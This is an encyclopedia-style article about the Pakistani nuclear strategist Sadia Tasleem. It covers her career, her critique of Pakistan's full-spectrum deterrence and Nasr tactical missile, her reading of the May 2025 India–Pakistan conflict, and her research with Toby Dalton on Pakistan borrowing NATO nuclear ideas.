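# Sadia Tasleem: career and work on Pakistan's nuclear strategy

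## Her career and the nuclear policy she studies

Sadia Tasleem is a scholar of nuclear strategy who teaches in the Department of Defence and Strategic Studies at Quaid-i-Azam University in Islamabad. She writes about what the Pakistani state wants its nuclear weapons to do, where its ideas about them come from, and why so few people in the country argue against them. Pakistan's present policy rests on the promise that nuclear weapons will prevent aggression at every level of conflict. Tasleem (2026) called that promise "huge but false" in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*.

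This puts her at odds with most people in her field. Tasleem (2016), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine*, found that Pakistan's policymakers and most of its security analysts believe almost unquestioningly that nuclear weapons prevent war. People who hold this view are deterrence optimists. Deterrence sceptics doubt that the weapons prevent war, or think the cost is too high. The Islamabad research institute CISS (2025) marked Youm-e-Takbeer, the anniversary of Pakistan's first nuclear tests, with a seminar whose title expressed the optimists' view, describing the nuclear programme as "Guarantor of Peace and Stability in South Asia". Optimists also argue that Pakistan has had little choice. Akhtar (2026), in *Pakistan's nuclear realities versus alarmist myths*, maintains that the country's doctrine has changed over the decades, but always in response to its security environment.

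Pakistan's nuclear policy had critics before Tasleem. Nayyar, Mian and Ramana (2018) recall public protests in both India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests, though the protesters came mostly from a small circle of academics, anti-nuclear activists, left-wing parties and civil society groups. Several city-based peace groups in Pakistan formed the Pakistan Peace Coalition in early 1999. Fifteen years later Hoodbhoy and Mian (2014), who belong to that small circle themselves, wrote that Pakistan still had dissent but no national debate about the bomb. Tasleem differs from these critics mainly because she works inside the profession that supplies most of the policy's defenders. She teaches in a department of defence studies and once worked at a research institute of the National Defence University.

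### Posts, fellowships and study

*Sadia Tasleem*, a profile in the online magazine South Asian Voices, lists four posts without dates. If the list runs from latest to earliest, the first of these posts was as a lecturer in international relations at the National University of Modern Languages in Islamabad. She then became a research associate at the International Islamic University, and later a senior research scholar at the Institute for Strategic Studies, Research and Analysis, part of the National Defence University, before moving to Quaid-i-Azam University. She was certainly at Quaid-i-Azam by the time of a fellowship she held in 2014 and 2015.

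The earliest firm date in her career is 2006, when she won a research award from the Regional Centre for Strategic Studies (RCSS), a South Asian research body. She won it for a monograph titled "Indo-US Nuclear Cooperation: Altering Strategic Positioning & Shifting Balance of Power in South Asia", according to *Sadia Tasleem*, a biographical note from her fellowship period. India and the United States were then negotiating an agreement that would open civilian nuclear trade to India, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many in Pakistan feared that imported fuel for India's power stations would free its own uranium for bombs. Ten years later, Tasleem listed the agreement among the developments that Pakistani analysts thought might allow India to destroy Pakistan's arsenal in a single strike.

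From 2014 to 2015 she was a Robin Copeland Memorial Fellow for Nonproliferation, with a project on building support for nuclear restraint inside Pakistan. The American non-profit CRDF Global created the one-year fellowship. It is for women from emerging nations who are early or midway through their careers and could become leaders in nonproliferation and nuclear security (CRDF Global, *First Robin Copeland Memorial Fellowship Alumni Panel*, 2020). Pourrat (2016) names Carnegie Corporation, a grant-making foundation in New York, as its supporter.

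That foundation is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Washington think tank that published Tasleem's 2016 paper on nuclear doctrine in a collection of regional views. In 2019, Tasleem and Toby Dalton, the co-director of the Endowment's Nuclear Policy Program, published *Nuclear Emulation*, an article on Pakistan's borrowing of NATO ideas, in the *Washington Quarterly*.

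She has been a core member of the Program on Strategic Stability Evaluation (POSSE), where she worked on strategic stability, how states learn to handle nuclear weapons, and how knowledge about those weapons spreads. She also belongs to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament (APLN). According to its profile of her, *Sadia Tasleem*, the network has more than a hundred members from eighteen countries, including former political, diplomatic and military leaders, and works for a world in which states contain, reduce and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. APLN still called her a member when it posted an extract from her August 2026 article in the Bulletin. She also writes for non-specialists. She has written for South Asian Voices about the role of nuclear weapons in Pakistan's party politics, and she reviewed a book on the Pakistan Army by the retired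 American colonel David O. Smith.

While teaching, she has pursued a doctorate at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver on how nuclear deterrence came to dominate Pakistani thinking. *The Limits of Anti-Nuclear Critique in Pakistan* (Tasleem and Ramana, July 2024) places her in the university's Interdisciplinary Studies Graduate Program. Her co-author, M. V. Ramana, teaches public policy at the same university. Her published profiles describe her as a PhD candidate but do not list her earlier degrees or a completion date for the doctorate.

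### From the 1998 tests to minimum credible deterrence

In May 1998 India carried out its first nuclear tests since 1974. Pakistan responded seventeen days later with five explosions in the Chagai hills, as South Asia Times' *From Atoms for Peace to Nuclear Deterrence* recounts. Although a civilian government made the final decision and scientists and engineers had done much of the work, the army gained a great deal. In Tasleem's account, the bomb strengthened the military's claim to be the nation's indispensable guardian and justified its leading role in strategic decisions.

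Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. For the threat to work, the opponent has to believe that the weapons could still reach their targets and that the country's leaders would actually give the order. Whether the weapons could reach their targets depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that keeps all its missiles at a few known sites may lack this capability, while a country with missiles on submarines probably has it, because an attacker would struggle to find and sink every submarine at once. Whether leaders would give the order is a judgement about people, and much of the argument over Pakistan's policy depends on that judgement.

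Pakistan wants its nuclear weapons to deter conventional (non-nuclear) attacks as well as nuclear ones. India has larger conventional forces, and the gap has been growing, so Pakistan has always kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first. It might do so if Indian armoured divisions were breaking through and its army could not stop them. This possibility is meant to deter India from launching such an attack. Tasleem found broad agreement on this point among Pakistani academics and officials, and identified two goals behind the policy: to deter Indian aggression of either kind and, if that fails, to deny India victory.

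India has declared the opposite policy, no first use, although Prasad (2025) notes that remarks by some Indian officials have raised doubts about how firm it is. Hooey, writing in an American military journal, argues that India largely modelled its doctrine on those of the established nuclear powers, while Pakistan avoided the constraint of no first use and set out to exploit deterrence to its full advantage.

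Pakistan has never published a formal doctrine for using its nuclear weapons. Its officials defend this by saying that if India knew exactly which act would bring a nuclear response, it could plan an attack that stopped just short of it. Researchers have had to work out the doctrine from speeches, interviews, missile tests and official press releases, as Tasleem did in her 2016 paper. Some parts of the doctrine have hardly changed, such as the option of using nuclear weapons first and a voluntary halt to nuclear test explosions since 1998. Tasleem thought that Pakistan might end this halt if India resumed testing.

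Pakistan's early declared policy was minimum credible deterrence, which meant keeping only the arsenal it needed to deter India. This was supposed to prevent an arms race, but officials described the minimum as "dynamic" rather than static, so it set no upper limit on the arsenal. Suppose ten missiles are enough to deter India, and India then builds a defence that can stop half of them. Pakistan now needs twenty missiles, or missiles of another kind, to make the same threat. Something like this happened when India invested in ballistic missile defence and Pakistan developed the Babur, a cruise missile with a range of about 700 kilometres, to get around it. Pakistan could expand its forces and still say its policy was the same.

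### Cold Start, Nasr and full-spectrum deterrence

The larger change addressed the threat of a small war rather than a full invasion. Cold Start is the common name for an Indian army plan for fast, limited attacks into Pakistan. Indian forces would cross the border without a long, visible mobilisation, seize a small strip of territory and stop, hoping to stay below the point at which Pakistan would use nuclear weapons. India could then use the land it held to bargain.

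Pakistani writing on the subject tends to overstate how certain it is that India has such a plan. An issue brief from the Indian think tank ORF (2018) called the evidence "far from unequivocal". India took no military action after the 2008 terrorist attacks on Mumbai, an obvious occasion for a limited strike, and many observers concluded that Cold Start had little substance. But the same brief cited a newer joint doctrine of the Indian armed forces as a sign that a proactive offensive strategy does exist. Despite the uncertainty, Pakistan's military planners prepared for what India could do, as planners usually do with an opponent.

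In 2011 Pakistan first tested Nasr (Hatf IX), a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres. It is a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a short-range one for use on the battlefield. In *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability*, Ahmed (2016) presents such weapons as a response to India's limited-war strategy. Before Nasr, Pakistan relied on the threat of massive retaliation, chiefly against Indian cities. That threat may be believable as an answer to a full invasion, but it is much less so as an answer to the loss of a few villages. India would surely destroy Pakistani cities in return, and Indian generals might bet that no government in Islamabad would accept that exchange. A small nuclear weapon fired at an advancing column looks like something a government might really use. The drawback, as Tasleem noted, is a lower nuclear threshold, meaning that Pakistan would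 now consider using nuclear weapons earlier in a war and over smaller stakes.

In 2013 Pakistan named its wider approach full-spectrum deterrence, the policy of deterring attacks at every level, including limited conventional ones. According to Tasleem, officials first dropped the word "minimum", then replaced "credible minimum" with "full-spectrum", and later began to use both terms together. The combined use reflects the official position that full-spectrum deterrence is the old policy adapted to new Indian capabilities. Tasleem and Dalton also see a consistent logic behind the new terms, but they are far more critical of where it has led. Other observers regard Nasr and the missiles that followed it as evidence of a new doctrine.

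At the long-range end of the spectrum, Pakistan announced in March 2015 that it had successfully tested the Shaheen III, a ballistic missile with a range of 2,750 kilometres. Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to the country's National Command Authority, said the missile had to reach the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, far out in the Bay of Bengal, where India was beginning to build strategic bases. Otherwise India could have kept nuclear forces there out of Pakistan's reach. Counterforce targeting means attacking an enemy's weapons and bases, while countervalue targeting means attacking its cities and industry. Pakistan had long planned for countervalue targeting, but Tasleem took the Shaheen III and Nasr together as a sign that it might be moving towards a mixture of the two.

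New weapons also put pressure on command and control, the people, rules and systems a state uses to hold its nuclear weapons and to order or stop their use. The National Command Authority heads Pakistan's system, and control has been highly centralised. When Tasleem wrote in 2016, Pakistan kept its warheads apart from their missiles and did not deploy them in peacetime. This makes theft, accidents and unauthorised launches less likely, but it suits battlefield missiles badly because an officer facing a tank column may have only hours to receive a warhead and permission to fire it. Submarines pose a similar problem because a crew at sea must have its warheads on board.

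Much of Tasleem's research concerns the effect of such choices on strategic stability, a condition in which no side has reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Some writers use the term more broadly. For example, a policy brief from the Norwegian institute NUPI describes strategic stability in southern Asia as depending on crisis stability, deterrence stability and arms race stability. The distinction matters for Pakistan because a weapon can improve one kind of stability and weaken another. A missile that discourages an invasion may also lead the enemy to build more weapons, or tempt it to destroy the missile early in a crisis.

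The arsenal has become large and varied. Mian (2022) lists aircraft bombs, ballistic missiles of several ranges, and cruise missiles launched from land, air and sea, as well as the battlefield missile. Pakistan's first weapons used highly enriched uranium, but the country now relies more on plutonium, which allows lighter and more compact warheads. It has built four military reactors to produce plutonium, the first of which started up in 1998. Citing the Federation of American Scientists, Prasad put the 2025 totals at around 180 warheads for India and around 170 for Pakistan.

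Both countries' postures have continued to shift. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has for the first time counted some of India's warheads, 12 out of 190, as deployed. In June 2026 the former Pakistani ambassador Akram (2026), in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, described this as a dangerous escalation because it involves joining warheads to their delivery systems. Pakistan has put new effort into conventional arms since a short war with India in May 2025, in which Indian missiles struck deep inside Pakistan. It has raised defence spending and set up an Army Rocket Force Command. Tasleem takes this as a sign that conventional force has displaced nuclear weapons at the top of Pakistan's military strategy.

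## Does a larger arsenal make Pakistan safer?

The officers who built Pakistan's arsenal believe that its growing variety has kept the country out of a major war. Khalid Kidwai ran the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the nuclear programme, for its first 15 years. He set out the case for full-spectrum deterrence plainly at a Washington conference in March 2015, and the Carnegie Endowment published the transcript as *A Conversation with Gen. Khalid Kidwai* (2015).

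According to Kidwai, Indian planners had noticed that none of Pakistan's missiles suited a small battle close to the border. Under Cold Start, they would exploit this gap by sending in eight or nine brigade-sized groups within 48 to 96 hours. Pakistan built the Nasr missile to close the gap. Kidwai argued that Nasr makes nuclear war less likely if it makes Indian leaders think twice, or ten times, before they attack.

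India's declared policy is to answer even a small nuclear attack with massive retaliation. Kidwai called this unrealistic because Pakistan would still have enough weapons to do the same to India, so Indian leaders would be risking their own cities in response to an attack on a column of tanks. His argument only works if Pakistan backs the small missile with a large force that can survive an attack, so he treats the arsenal as a single system. According to *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), by 2023 he was describing its coverage as running "from zero meters to 2750 kilometers".

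Cruise missiles also have a place in this system because they fly low, which helps them get past defences designed to stop ballistic missiles. Weapons at sea would secure Pakistan's ability to retaliate, since Kidwai doubted that any land-based force was certain to survive a first strike. He expected Pakistan to have a sea-based force within a few years. Eleven years later, Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, still described the submarine-launched Babur-3 as under development.

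Pakistan's geography and small defence budget strengthen the case. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons (TNW)*, the retired brigadier Yamin (2015) pointed out that American Cold War planners could accept losing some German territory before they used battlefield weapons. Pakistan is narrow and has no land to spare. Its defence budget for 2014–15 was 700 billion rupees, about $7 billion, while India's was $38 billion. Yamin saw short-range nuclear weapons as one of the few ways a poor country with hardly any foreign arms suppliers could make up the difference.

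Kazmi, an adviser to the Strategic Plans Division, offers a more recent defence in *Chaghai, Marka-e-Haq and Deterrence by Design*. Kazmi repeats the official view that full-spectrum deterrence is not a new doctrine, and adds that Pakistan never described Nasr as a tactical nuclear weapon, because nothing about nuclear weapons is tactical. But Kidwai used the term freely in 2015, and Pakistan's foreign secretary used it later that year. The word matters because "tactical" suggests a weapon for winning a battle, while Pakistani officials want India to believe that any nuclear use could lead to general destruction.

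### How Tasleem reads an unwritten doctrine

To work out the doctrine, Tasleem compared the wording of the military's press releases over several years. Between 2010 and 2014, their wording changed from "minimum" to "full-spectrum" deterrence. She then considered what each new missile would be useful for, and how Pakistan would have to store, deploy and control it. In April 2015 she also emailed questions to Yamin, the scholar Rifaat Hussain and Feroz Hassan Khan, a former arms control director at the Strategic Plans Division.

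Weapons are less reliable evidence of a doctrine than words, because a state may test a missile for several reasons. In her notes, Tasleem records suggestions that the Shaheen III test was related to Pakistan's space programme or to bargaining with the United States. She is usually careful to write that a new weapon "may" require a change of posture, rather than that the change has happened.

Tasleem found two constants, the halt to nuclear testing and the option of first use. The latter has, if anything, become more explicit. President Asif Ali Zardari spoke in favour of no first use in 2008, and the military objected. In May 2024 Kidwai said outright that Pakistan does not have a no-first-use policy. But as Tasleem noted, a country that plans to use nuclear weapons first needs good intelligence, early warning and forces that can act quickly.

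Pakistan's peacetime arrangements are in dispute partly because they make quick action difficult. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of the country's missile complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts at different places. The veteran diplomat Munir Akram feared that India could destroy Pakistan's offensive systems at the start of a war, so he wanted missiles on higher alert, some of them in hardened silos, and at least one nuclear submarine. Tasleem thought Akram exaggerated India's capabilities and ignored the dangers of deploying weapons in advance. Naeem Salik, another former official of the Strategic Plans Division, wanted greater readiness without a hair-trigger alert. The meaning of "minimum" is also unsettled.

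Pakistan's doctrine was moving from massive retaliation to graduated response, in which the scale of a nuclear reply depends on the scale of the attack. Its newer missiles were also creating pressure to let commanders in the field or at sea decide when to fire. Tasleem could find no clear explanation of how the apparent move towards mixed targeting would improve deterrence.

Kidwai justified the Shaheen III by saying that India must not gain a second-strike capability on its distant islands. Later in the same conversation, he said that a second-strike capability was stabilising and that Pakistan should have one. If so, India's should be stabilising too, because an India that feared losing its reserve weapons would have a reason to use them early.

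### The Nasr dilemma

Most of Nasr's problems come from its short range of 60 kilometres. Ahmed describes Cold Start as an Indian plan to push up to 50 kilometres into Pakistan. A Nasr launcher 50 kilometres behind the border could reach only 10 kilometres into India, so Pakistan would probably fire it at Indian troops on Pakistani soil. A launcher within 10 kilometres of the border could reach much further into India, but it would be in the path of the invasion. A missile with a range of several hundred kilometres could reach India from the rear.

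Pakistan might also not have time to deploy its weapons in a crisis. Tasleem described the difficulty in a talk at the University of Karachi in January 2015, which Dawn's *We are adding to our nuclear arsenal* (2015) reported. Pakistan would have to take the weapons out of caves or tunnels and move them to their launch sites, and India could work out how long this would take and attack in the meantime. Deploying them before a crisis would avoid the delay, but India could then strike them at their launch sites. An officer cut off from headquarters would need authority to fire, and the risks of accidental use or theft by militants would grow.

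Pakistan's official answer, as Ahmed summarises it, is that it will neither place Nasr in forward positions nor delegate its use to field commanders. This removes most of the danger if the policy holds through the first days of a war. Khan doubted that it would, expecting battle effectiveness to "trump centralized control". Some Pakistani scholars say instead that Nasr deters limited strikes by existing, and that Pakistan would not use it at once. Tasleem objected that this defeats the purpose of a short-range missile, which is to make an early nuclear response believable.

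Her objection may set too high a standard for Nasr. The weapon could deter an Indian general who is merely unsure whether Pakistan would use it. Even Khan, who called such weapons "extremely destabilizing", accepted that their presence might create enough uncertainty to stop India from carrying on a conventional war. But India already faced uncertainty before Pakistan first tested Nasr in 2011. Kidwai's own examples of India failing to find room for a limited war are the crises of 2001–02 and 2008. Salik concluded that the older deterrent had been working and that Pakistan should have trusted it. Nasr's benefit is therefore limited to any extra caution it causes in India, which Pakistan has to weigh against the extra risks.

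As a partial solution, Ahmed suggests that Pakistan could fire its Abdali and Ghaznavi missiles, with ranges of 180 and 280 kilometres, on high trajectories at targets near the border. The launchers could then stay further back, and the missiles could carry larger warheads. This would reduce the danger but also make Nasr less necessary. In Karachi, Tasleem asked whether Pakistan could do without Nasr, and whether the country would really face annihilation if it did.

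Some critics also doubt how much Nasr could achieve in battle. The physicists Pervez Hoodbhoy, A. H. Nayyar and Zia Mian argue that each weapon would destroy only a few tanks and armoured vehicles. Pakistan would therefore need many of them, and critics whom Tasleem cites doubted that it had enough nuclear material. Kristensen and colleagues report an estimate of about 580 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium in early 2024, enough for roughly 100 simple warheads across all of Pakistan's missiles. Pakistan could make others from its much larger stock of enriched uranium, though plutonium suits small missiles better. Other critics question whether Pakistan can rely on a new miniature warhead without a nuclear test, which would end its testing moratorium.

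Yamin supports the Nasr missile, but he raised perhaps the hardest question, of how Pakistan would protect its own people from fallout if it used the missile on its own territory. He asked whether the country had shelters, plans for mass evacuation, or enough water to decontaminate people and equipment, and he wanted parliament to debate the matter.

### If deterrence fails

Tasleem found that Pakistani analysts wrote a great deal about preventing a war and very little about stopping one. Khan told her that neither India nor Pakistan had much idea how to end a war except by bringing in other countries, especially the United States. Hussain saw no clarity on the subject and added that any plan might be secret. Yamin disagreed, saying that Pakistan's leaders had experience of managing escalation and practised it in war games. Tasleem accepted that a secret plan might exist, but a plan unknown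 to India would not help Indian leaders recognise an attempt to stop the fighting.

She traced the silence to the beliefs that deterrence will not fail and that, if it does, nothing can limit the war that follows. Some strategists also worry that discussing ways to stop would reveal how much Pakistan is prepared to endure. Yet the scenarios she collected begin with limited events, such as a terrorist attack in India followed by air strikes or a short ground offensive. Khan, who had taken part in many simulation games, expected that even a "limited" Indian attack would cross two or three of Pakistan's declared thresholds for nuclear use, including the destruction of its forces and the strangling of its economy. Pakistan has promised to deter such an attack with nuclear weapons, so holding back would damage the credibility of its whole policy. The policy could therefore make restraint harder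 for Pakistan's leaders, although it was intended to give them more choices.

Fear of nuclear war, foreign diplomacy, and the separation of warheads from missiles had helped to prevent escalation in earlier crises. Deploying Nasr missiles with their warheads would end that separation. Tasleem could not tell whether official plans relied on foreign diplomacy, and she warned that Pakistan might no longer see the United States as an honest broker, given Washington's closer ties with India.

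Tasleem recommended that Pakistan study every likely route into a crisis and design its military strategy to keep the threshold for nuclear use as high as possible. She also wanted nuclear weapons to play a smaller role in coercion and fighting. She suggested that agreements with countries that have advanced reconnaissance could help verify alarming reports about the enemy. She proposed that India and Pakistan legally commit to keeping communication channels open, and that at least two senior military and political leaders from each side meet at the start of hostilities to work out what each country stands to gain and lose.

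The meeting of leaders seems the least likely of these to happen, because politicians would have to sit down with the enemy just when public anger is greatest. Neither studying the routes into a crisis nor keeping the Nasr missile out of the field would need India's consent. Nasr's defenders would say, however, that keeping it out of the field gives up the caution the missile is supposed to produce.

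### How much is enough

Tasleem concluded that Pakistan's existing forces "may prove sufficient" because the country does not need to win a nuclear war or make itself invulnerable. She complained that hardly anyone had assessed what the Shaheen III added, and that advocates of nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air had not explained why the existing arsenal was inadequate. However, she did not calculate how many weapons would survive an Indian first strike, and Akram's fears depend on that number.

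In Karachi she had been blunter, saying that Pakistan was adding weapons "to the point where it has become dangerous for us". Pakistan measures its needs against India's forces, and India also arms against China, so Pakistan cannot set its own limit. Tasleem called this a nuclear competition rather than an arms race, because the two countries are too unequal to copy each other as the superpowers did. She thought that scientists' interests and the technology were also driving the expansion. Pakistan was paying for it while facing threats at home, and had to manage and protect each new weapon, including against cyber attack. She preferred China's Cold War approach of relying on a modest arsenal.

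Two months later the moderator in Washington asked Kidwai whether so poor a country could afford the programme. Kidwai said that nuclear weapons cost a fraction of what Pakistan spent on conventional forces, and that total defence spending was only about 3 to 3.5 per cent of national income. He called it "money well spent", saying that conventional war had not come to Pakistan since 1971. Neither he nor Dawn's report of Tasleem's talk gave a figure for the nuclear programme, so the argument about cost remains one about spending priorities. Kidwai also denied that the expansion was open-ended. He thought the planned numbers would be more or less adequate for at least another ten to 15 years, though new Indian programmes might require some additions.

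Current estimates give him some support. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the stockpile has stayed at about 170 warheads since 2023. EurAsian Times (2026) reports, citing figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that Pakistan added no warheads in 2025, although it accumulated more nuclear material and kept developing new missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think the stockpile could reach about 200 by the late 2020s, but they expect it to level off unless India expands its forces significantly. They have less confidence in these estimates than in those for most other nuclear-armed states, because Pakistan publishes so little. The longer record is less reassuring, because in 1999 American military intelligence projected that Pakistan would have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020, less than half the current estimate.

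### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it described as terrorist infrastructure across the border. The fighting grew to include missiles, drones and artillery. Pakistan launched its main response on 10 May, and a ceasefire followed American diplomacy and contact between the two armies. Almost 70 people died.

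Pervaiz, in *One Year After Pahalgam*, counts these as the first deep strikes across the international border since both countries became openly nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues examined repair contracts that point to damage at several Pakistani air bases, including Sargodha. Analysts once thought the F-16s there had a nuclear role. In her 2016 paper, Tasleem listed punitive air strikes after a terrorist attack among the ways a war might begin, and noted that Pakistani writers had paid little attention to them.

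Kazmi maintains that nuclear deterrence "worked fully" in May 2025, and that the avoidance of further escalation proves it. That is not proof, since India may never have wanted a larger war and American diplomacy may have helped to end this one. Still, most people would give nuclear weapons some credit. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), a study of India's approach, accepts that they have helped to prevent full-scale war since 1998.

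Akhtar's defence is more careful. She argues that deterrence worked "at the level at which it was designed to work", by preventing general war, while leaving room for limited strikes. This fits the events better than Kazmi's account, but it sets a lower standard than Kidwai did. He had said that Pakistan's weapons covered every level of conflict and blocked "serious military operations" by India. The policy fell short of that claim in May 2025. Its defenders can reply that Nasr was meant specifically to stop Indian brigades from crossing the border, and none crossed. But none had crossed in 2001–02 or 2008 either, so it is unclear from this episode whether Nasr made a difference.

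Tasleem went further in August 2026, arguing that nuclear weapons had made the crisis harder to manage. Any Pakistani missile with a conventional warhead might have looked to India like the start of a nuclear attack, so Pakistan had to consider how India would interpret its reply as well as what the reply would hit. She offers no testimony from the decision-makers. Kazmi would probably accept that both governments were cautious and count their caution as a success for deterrence. Tasleem wrote that the conflict does not "explicitly" disprove deterrence.

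The confusion over the National Command Authority supports her concern about misjudgement. Early reports said the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority on 10 May, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. Akhtar also says there was no meeting, and interprets this as deliberate restraint. For Tasleem, whether the reports were true matters less than the fact that people were discussing nuclear command while the fighting continued. India had reason to take such reports seriously, because a real meeting in 2019 had come with what Kristensen and colleagues call a thinly veiled nuclear threat.

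Tasleem's 2016 warning about the mechanisms for ending a crisis has gained support from the other side of the debate. Akhtar concedes that the weak arrangements between the two armies could not have produced the ceasefire alone. She wants a formal system for crisis communication, with rapid checking of false reports and military and diplomatic channels that stay open. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* also found existing mechanisms for controlling escalation inadequate.

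None of these accounts suggests that more warheads would have prevented the Indian strikes. Akhtar and Kazmi want Pakistan to keep full-spectrum deterrence and to strengthen its conventional forces, so that it can respond to a limited attack without nuclear weapons. Akhtar expects the new Army Rocket Force Command to help by separating conventional missiles from nuclear ones more clearly. That separation would also partly address Tasleem's worry about misread launches, provided that Indian officers trusted it when a missile was already in the air.

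## Where Pakistan's nuclear ideas come from, and who questions them

Pakistan's plan to use small nuclear weapons against a stronger army has a Cold War precedent. NATO, the Western military alliance, believed the Soviet bloc had superior conventional forces. In the 1960s it adopted flexible response, a strategy of answering an attack at a matching level, with battlefield nuclear weapons if needed. In *Nuclear Emulation*, Tasleem and Dalton argue that Pakistan adopted this strategy as a concept without resolving its practical problems. NATO had struggled with where to put the weapons, who could order their use, and whether the Soviet Union would believe the threat.

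Tasleem and Dalton use the term "nuclear emulation" for one state's adoption of another's nuclear ideas and policies. Other scholars had already noticed that Pakistan's nuclear ideas resembled NATO's. Tasleem and Dalton tried to find out how those ideas had reached Pakistan by examining what Pakistani strategists write, read and teach.

Tasleem had been working on the question for some years. In the Karachi talk that Dawn reported, she said that certain American theories were so entrenched in Pakistani universities that scientists and policymakers could not think of another kind of deterrence. She named Kenneth Waltz, who argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more stable, and Herman Kahn, who wrote about how a nuclear war might be fought and survived. Reliance on such theorists is easy to find in print. *Deterrence and stability in South Asia* (Ahmad, 2018), a newspaper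 column, opens with Kahn and then lists several other Western strategists, including Waltz.

### What Pakistani strategists read and cite

Tasleem and Dalton started with Pakistan's top three journals on national security. Of the 890 articles these journals published over roughly 20 years from 1998, 97 dealt with nuclear topics, including nuclear energy. Only 31 dealt with deterrence, which is remarkably few for a country that depends so heavily on it. Of those 31, 23 used American or NATO policy in the Cold War, mostly as a standard model to explain, recommend or justify Pakistan's choices.

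They also surveyed about 15,000 articles published in English-language dailies between May 1998 and March 2018, and found about 400 opinion pieces and editorials on nuclear issues. NATO's strategy was one of the most prominent themes in the pieces about Pakistan's deterrence policy, though the article gives no count. The survey did not cover the Urdu press, which many more Pakistanis read.

Seven of the nine best-known Pakistani books on nuclear weapons compared the country's choices with NATO's Cold War policies. Two of the seven are collections by opponents of the bomb, one edited by Hoodbhoy and the other by Smitu Kothari and Zia Mian, and these used the comparison to argue for alternatives. The other five used it to explain or justify Pakistan's policy, or to point out or recommend imitation of NATO.

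University teaching helps to explain the pattern. Tasleem and Dalton collected 12 syllabuses from 1996 to 2012 from three universities, including Tasleem's own. Early classics of American strategy by Bernard Brodie, Henry Kissinger and Thomas Schelling appeared on them repeatedly. A dozen scholars and researchers in Islamabad and Rawalpindi, including three heads of department, named much the same authors when asked what students must read. They also named a book in which Waltz and Scott Sagan debate the dangers of nuclear weapons, but Tasleem and Dalton had the impression that lecturers taught it to confirm Waltz's side.

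The samples are small, and teaching may have changed since 2012, but the journals, newspapers, books, syllabuses and interviews all support the same conclusion. The borrowing is often easy to recognise. In 1998 the retired general Kamal Matinuddin justified a large arsenal by appealing to the delicate "balance of terror", a phrase from a 1959 article by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter. In 2011 Akhtar defended the Nasr missile with Schelling's "rationality of irrationality", the idea that an opponent who seems capable of madness is harder to attack.

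Munir Akram used the NATO comparison to explain Nasr as a response to India's larger army. Other writers use it to answer foreign critics, arguing that Pakistan should be able to do what worked for NATO. An article in the armed forces' magazine *Hilal* simply announced that Pakistan had "opted for flexible response". Few of these writers discussed how NATO had planned to carry out the strategy. The strategist they cite most often is Brodie, usually for a single passage from 1946 in which he wrote that armed forces must now avert wars instead of winning them.

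### Bounded learning

Tasleem and Dalton call this bounded learning, a term from research on how policies spread between countries. Bounded learning relies on shortcuts, such as copying a familiar case that seems to fit, whereas a government that learns rationally studies a range of experience, including failures, and changes its mind when the evidence requires it. NATO was a familiar case because many Pakistani officers and scholars had studied in the West and could read English far more easily than Chinese.

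First use is their clearest example. Pakistani writers often point out that NATO, too, was prepared to use nuclear weapons first. But most of them ignore the early warning, intelligence and high readiness that first use requires, and Tasleem and Dalton found no sign of these in public information about Pakistan's programme. The gap is even odder because most Pakistani analysts don't believe India's promise of no first use, and a country that fears a nuclear first strike needs early warning even more.

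The same selective reading appears elsewhere. Pakistani supporters of tactical nuclear weapons cite Western arguments from the 1950s but leave out NATO's later debates about whether such weapons were useful. Writers who want nuclear weapons at sea tend to ignore Western studies of how hard it is to keep a sea-based force safe from attack.

The programme is secret, however, and Tasleem and Dalton admit that they have little credible evidence about how Pakistan's forces operate. They cite an American participant in informal exchanges who said that senior Pakistani officers had privately acknowledged examining NATO's experience. The planners may have thought harder about these problems than the published literature suggests.

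*The Quetta Experience* (Smith, 2018) gives the argument some support with a rare view from inside the army. It draws on the observations of American officers, including Smith, who studied at the Pakistan Army's Command and Staff College between 1977 and 2014. Reviewing the book for South Asian Voices, Tasleem highlighted his finding that the college taught almost nothing of substance about nuclear issues. Most students assumed that a war with India would end before either side used nuclear weapons.

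Tasleem was wary of the evidence because some of the Americans knew the local languages and culture better than others, and because Pakistan's security institutions often show foreigners only what they want them to see. She also questioned Smith's conclusion that Pakistan would have to escalate quickly to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. She asked why the college neglected to train officers for early use if it was a real possibility, and why Pakistan showed restraint after India's air strike at Balakot in 2019. She thought outsiders could only speculate about Pakistan's actual strategy. The war plans might still cover early use even though the college doesn't teach it, since the Strategic Plans Division could keep those plans to itself. But the college's graduates might one day have to command troops close to a Nasr battery.

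Mansoor Ahmed is one of two Pakistani scholars quoted by Tasleem and Dalton who doubt that the NATO comparison fits. He accepts that Pakistan appears to be following flexible response, but stresses that NATO planned precise attacks on military targets. He saw no evidence that Pakistan had such plans, had deployed its tactical weapons, or had reorganised its forces to fight a nuclear war. To Ahmed, this suggests that Pakistan wants only to deter, but Tasleem and Dalton see similar gaps as signs that it has not worked out how it would carry out its threat. They also warn that present restraint may not last. American strategists, for example, were discussing launch on warning (firing missiles before the enemy's arrive) in 1958, but the United States did not have everything it needed to do this effectively until 1979.

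Tughral Yamin rejects the comparison with Cold War Germany because Pakistan has no land to spare, but he arrives at much the same policy. NATO's battlefield weapons also served to tie the United States to the defence of its allies, a purpose Pakistan's weapons lack because it has no alliance of that kind to hold together.

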